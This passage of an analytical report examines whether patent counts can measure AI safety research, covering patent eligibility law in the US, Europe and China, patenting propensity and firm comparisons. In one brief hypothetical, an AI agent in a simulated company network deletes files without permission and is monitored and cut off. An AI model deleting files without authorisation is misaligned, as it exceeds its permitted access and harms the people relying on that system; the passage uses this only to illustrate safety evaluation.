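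Nobody seems to have applied a fixed window to AI safety papers, although most of the data are public. The June 2024 version of *Reliance on Science* (2024), a database of citations from patents to papers, runs through 2023 and identifies papers by their OpenAlex numbers. ETO's list of AI safety papers is also based on OpenAlex, so an analyst could match the two without comparing titles. Papers from 2015 would have about eight years of citations and papers from 2018 about five. Those periods are too short to measure a ten-year delay, but long enough to show whether patents cite newer safety papers sooner than older ones.

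## Why much safety research is never patented

Late grants and citations eventually appear in the record, but a lot of research never leads to a patent at all. Before a result can appear in a count of patent families, several things have to happen:

1. The result is of a kind that patent law covers.
2. It is still new, and not obvious, when the owner files.
3. The owner decides to file.
4. The patent office publishes the application.
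5. The analyst's search finds it.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 results on AI safety. Patent law covers 60 of them, 40 of those are still new enough to patent, and the laboratory applies for patents on ten. A search with 70% recall would then find seven, and the 93 results it misses may include the laboratory's best work.

The two legal conditions affect the number of applications less than the number of grants. An owner can apply to patent an idea that the law doesn't cover, and the patent office will usually publish the application anyway. The conditions reduce applications mainly by discouraging owners who expect a refusal.

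### The propensity to patent

The propensity to patent is the share of an organisation's inventions for which it applies for patents. Because this share varies, an organisation with fewer inventions can rank above one with more when they are compared by patent counts.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety results | 50 | 200 |
| Share on which the firm files | 60% | 5% |
| Patents | 30 | 10 |

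Firm A has three times as many patents as firm B, although firm B did four times as much research, assuming that their results are of similar importance. An analyst who knew what share of its results each firm patents could estimate the total number of results by dividing each firm's patents by that share (30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 for firm A and 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 for firm B).

Outsiders rarely know these figures, and small errors in them matter most for the firms that patent least. If the analyst guesses that firm B files on 2% of its results, the estimate rises to 500, while a guess of 10% cuts it to 100. An error of a few percentage points would barely change the estimate for firm A.

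A keyword search can widen the gap. If firm A's lawyers tend to use the word "explainable" and firm B's don't, the search might find 27 of A's patents and only 5 of B's.

### The rules on mathematics and software

Much safety research consists of mathematics, software or observations about models, which are hard to patent. In the United States, the patent office has recently become more willing than the courts to accept patents on such work.

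The office's current approach comes from *Ex parte Desjardins*, a September 2025 decision about a method for training one model on a series of tasks. The appeals panel agreed that the claims contained a mathematical concept, but accepted them because the method let the model learn new tasks without losing its ability on earlier ones, which improved how the model itself worked. In *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, Kim (2025) told examiners to apply this reasoning. The application must describe the improvement in enough detail for a specialist to recognise it, and the claim must include the steps that produce it.

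The Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patent cases, has been stricter. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), it rejected patents that only apply generic machine learning to a new kind of data. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025). Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* describes a similar decision in *Dental Monitoring v. Align* in July 2026. One of the claims covered taking an image of a patient's teeth, analysing it with a neural network, comparing the result with a set value and transmitting it. The court treated this as the abstract idea of collecting and analysing information and displaying the result. Another claim required training on more than 1,000 labelled images, but this did not make it eligible for a patent.

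The *Dental Monitoring* decision doesn't bind later panels, but on 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two more challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*). The patent office's guidance isn't binding law either. Mondaq's *The Progressively Well-Established Basis for AI Subject Matter Eligibility at the USPTO* quotes an examiner who questioned how to apply an earlier memo because it wasn't binding. A court may therefore invalidate a patent that the office has granted to a company.

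European law excludes mathematical methods from patenting only "as such", so a claim that uses a computer avoids the exclusion. The claim then faces a harder test, set out in *Mathematical methods*, a chapter of the European Patent Office's examination guidelines. When examiners decide whether an invention is obvious, they count the mathematics only if it helps to produce a technical effect. It can do so by serving a specific technical purpose, such as controlling an X-ray machine, or by exploiting the particular hardware it runs on.

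The EPO's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* accepts a neural network that identifies irregular heartbeats in a heart monitor. It doesn't accept sorting documents solely by their text, because that purpose is linguistic. It also doesn't accept sorting abstract data with no technical use, even if the algorithm has a valuable property such as robustness. A proof that a classifier is robust may therefore add nothing to a European patent application, even if it is excellent safety research.

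China applies two tests to inventions (DLA Piper, 2025). An invention can't consist only of rules for mental activity, such as an abstract algorithm, and it must use technical means that follow the laws of nature to solve a technical problem. China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Issues Guidelines for Patent Applications* translates examples from December 2024. A method that predicts food safety risks passes because food spoils according to natural laws, but one that predicts a region's prosperity fails because prosperity follows economic laws.

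In January 2026, China added to its patent examination guidelines an example of an invention that cannot be patented on ethical grounds. The example, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025), is a self-driving car that uses pedestrians' age and sex to choose whom to hit when a crash is unavoidable.

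### Four kinds of safety work

These rules favour some branches of safety research over others. The table gives likely outcomes, since no office has ruled on these exact examples.

| Work | Chance of a patent on the work itself | A version with a better chance |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability finding | Very low | A training method that uses the finding to improve the model |
| Benchmark | Very low | Software that runs the tests with less memory or computing time |
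| Safety evaluation | Low | A system that restricts the model when it fails |
| Runtime monitoring system | Fairly good | A monitor that changes what a machine does |

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity inside a language model that usually accompanies false answers. They can't patent this finding anywhere, because it is a fact about a mathematical object. If they develop a training method that suppresses the pattern and makes the answers more accurate, the US patent office might accept it under *Desjardins*. The EPO could object that better text isn't a technical purpose. China's office might object too, because its guidelines exclude a system that merely trains a neural network on an ordinary processor. Both offices would be more likely to accept the same method if the model recognised pedestrians in camera images.

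A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and a scoring rule, so it faces the objections to patenting abstract ideas and mental rules. Its makers also have little reason to want a patent, because a benchmark is useful only if other people adopt it. However, they might patent a system that divides the tests efficiently between different kinds of processor.

Testers might evaluate an AI agent's safety by putting it in a simulated company network and recording how often it deletes files without permission. If the software then compares that rate with a limit and sends a report, it closely resembles the rejected dental claim. Cutting off the agent's access after a failure would strengthen the application, because the test would then change how a computer system operates. In China, patentability also depends on what is being tested. Predicting when a braking system will fail on ice relies on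 natural laws, but this probably isn't true of predicting whether users will feel manipulated by a chatbot.

Runtime monitoring fits the rules best. Kim's memo lists two older court decisions that upheld patents on virus scanning and on detecting suspicious network activity. Quillmark's tool also processes medical images, a use that European and Chinese examiners readily treat as technical. Its original claim, which only raised an alert, would look weak after *Dental Monitoring*. The narrower claim, which withholds results from the hospital, has a better chance, though a court could still find it too generic. A monitor that flags abusive language in a chatbot's answers would be harder to patent in Europe because it sorts text by content.

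So a laboratory that studies how models work internally could do as much safety research as a company that makes monitoring tools but hold far fewer patents, even if both were equally keen to file for them.

### Publishing before filing

An eligible invention must also be new. A preprint, blog post or public code repository that reveals the invention before the filing date can destroy its novelty, even if the inventors published it themselves. A partial description can also prevent a patent by making the rest of the method obvious.

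Some countries allow a grace period, during which the inventors can file despite their own publication.

| Place | Effect of the inventors' own earlier publication |
|---|---|
| United States | No harm if they file within one year |
| Europe | Usually fatal; six-month exceptions cover abuse by others and certain official exhibitions |
| China | Usually fatal; six-month exceptions include certain official exhibitions and conferences, and disclosure without consent |

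The American rule is in section 102(b) of the patent statute. USPTO's *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure* (2024) treats it as an exception to the prior art, the earlier material that counts against an application. The European and Chinese exceptions are in Article 55 of the European Patent Convention and Article 24 of China's patent law, and an ordinary AI conference is unlikely to qualify under either.

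If Quillmark's engineers had posted a full description of their tool in December 2020, three months before they filed, they could still have got the American patent, but their Chinese application would almost certainly have failed. Researchers who publish quickly may therefore end up with patents only in the United States. An analyst who treats foreign filings as a sign of value would then underrate their inventions.

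A laboratory can avoid the problem by filing a patent application the day before it posts the paper. That requires someone to notice in time that the work might be patentable, and to pay a lawyer before anyone knows whether the idea will matter.

### Patents, papers, code and secrecy

A patent has to be worth more to the owner than the alternatives.

| Choice | Main attraction | Main drawback | Where an analyst could find it |
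|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | The right to stop others from using the method | Cost and public disclosure | Patent databases |
| Open publication | Credit and scrutiny; makes it harder for others to patent the idea later | Rivals can use the idea | Paper catalogues and websites |
| Code release | Wide use, and corrections from users | Rivals can use the software | Code repositories |
| Secrecy | Rivals and attackers learn less | No protection if someone else invents it | Usually nowhere |

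Patents work best when the owner can detect copying. Quillmark could buy a competitor's monitoring tool and see whether it withholds scans. A company that patented a safer way to train language models would find copying much harder to detect, because competitors train their models in private data centres. Also, although a patent can last 20 years, a defence against one generation of language models may be obsolete before an examiner reads the application.

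Safety researchers may also want competitors to use their methods. A patent owner can allow this with a pledge or a free licence, but publishing the method without patenting it is cheaper and legally clearer. Released code may still be covered by a patent, since some open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, include permission to use the contributors' relevant patents.

Secrecy makes the most sense for details that attackers could exploit, such as the exact rules by which a filter blocks requests for malware. It also suits methods that a company uses only internally. Patents are occasionally secret too. *Intellectual Property Measures in Context*, from the American government's science statistics agency (NCSES), notes that secrecy orders restrict information about a small number of inventions.

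One project can use every option. Quillmark could patent the step that withholds scans, publish the hospital trial, release the code for its statistical test and keep its alert thresholds secret. A patent count would include only the step that withholds scans.

### Which firms patent

The best American evidence on firms' choices comes from a government survey covering 2008 to 2015. *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) reports that 1.4% of firms obtained patents, but those firms made 87% of all investment in research and development. That 87% can include unpatented research, because it counts each patenting firm's whole research budget. For example, it would include all the research spending of a company with a large, secretive AI laboratory and a single patent on a door hinge.

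The survey found that firms considered ordinary patents less important than trade secrets, trademarks and copyrights. *Innovation and appropriability*, by Mezzanotti and Simcoe, reports that most firms put secrecy first. NCSES also finds that companies, even those that do research, rate secrecy above patents. A firm's size and industry were strongly related to its use of every kind of protection, but its age was not.

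A larger firm can be more likely to own a patent simply because it produces more results, even if it is no more inclined to patent each one. Suppose every result has a 5% chance of leading to a patent. A firm with ten results has a 40% chance of owning at least one patent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while a firm with 100 results has a chance of more than 99%. A survey that records only whether firms have patents would make the larger firm look much more inclined to patent, while a count of patents per result would show no difference on average.

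Small businesses' share of American patent applications fell from 25.3% in 2008 to 18.1% in 2018, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Small Business Innovation Measured by Patenting Activity* (2022). Yet small businesses rated patents as more important in 2018 than in 2011. An analyst couldn't have told from the patents alone whether small businesses' share of research had also fallen.

*Measuring AI Innovation with Trademark Data* (Castaldi, Castellacci and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI patents mostly capture inventions by large firms and specialised technology companies. It found that the Italian firms filing AI trademarks were different from those filing AI patents, more numerous, and more often in services. A consultancy that uses free explanation software to audit banks' loan models might well register a name for the service and have nothing to patent. Trademarks would be a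 useful second source on companies that sell AI safety services, though they reveal little about how the services work.

None of these studies measures how often developers patent AI safety work, so no one can use them to correct a ranking of safety patents.

### What patents add

Patents can still reveal industrial work that never becomes a paper. A steelmaker that builds a tool to check its furnace-control model gains little from presenting it at a machine-learning conference, but it may want to stop competitors from copying it. If it applies for a patent, the public can usually read the application.

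A patent application may contain details that a company would never put in a brochure. China's 2026 guidelines generally require an application on building or training a model to describe the necessary modules, layers or connections, along with the specific training steps and parameters. In one of the guidelines' examples, an application for a method of predicting cancer from blood tests and photographs of the face fails because it doesn't identify which of dozens of blood measurements matter and includes no data showing that the predictions are accurate.

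The EPO requires applicants to disclose the characteristics of the training data if the invention depends on them and a specialist couldn't easily work them out. Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines* reports that the latest edition of the guidelines says more about this duty. Applicants don't have to hand over the data or provide comprehensive proof, so a patent is better evidence of what the engineers designed than of how well it worked.

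Stricter disclosure rules may also keep some work out of patent records. A company that sees its training steps as its main advantage has more reason to keep them secret if it must describe them to get a patent.

### Comparisons that remain useful

Patent counts can still support a comparison if the propensity to patent is the same on both sides. For one firm in two periods:

Change in patents = change in research × change in propensity

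If a firm consistently patents 5% of its results and its patents rise from 10 to 20, its research output has probably doubled. An analyst can infer this without knowing that the share is 5%, as long as the share hasn't changed.

A change in filing policy makes a firm's patent counts unreliable for comparing its research output over time. Suppose firm B starts paying its engineers a bonus for each application, and the share of results it files on rises from 5% to 15%. If its research output falls from 200 results to 160 over the same period, its patents still rise from 10 to 24.

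Even if a firm's filing policy stays the same, its patent count can change when its mix of research does. A firm that always files on 20% of its monitoring tools and 2% of its interpretability results would file fewer patents if it shifted toward interpretability, even if its total research output stayed the same.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring results | 100 | 50 |
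| Interpretability results | 100 | 200 |
| All results | 200 | 250 |
| Patents | 22 | 14 |

The firm does 25% more research and gets 36% fewer patents. Counting the two subjects separately would show what happened, if the firm has enough patents in each.

Changes in the law can also affect filings. *Desjardins* may encourage American firms to file on training methods they would previously have published or kept secret, and *Dental Monitoring* may discourage others. An analyst who sees a jump in filings in 2026 should check whether it occurs across many unrelated companies, which would suggest a legal cause, or mainly in one.

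Another problem is that small patent counts can vary a lot by chance. If each of firm B's 200 results has an independent 5% chance of leading to a patent, the firm will usually get between 4 and 16 patents, so a rise from 10 to 14 could easily be luck.

Comparisons between firms need more caution, because outsiders can seldom confirm that two firms have the same patenting policy. It is best to compare firms of similar size that sell similar products in the same countries, such as two makers of hospital monitoring tools. Even then, their policies may differ because one has investors who like patents and the other is short of cash.
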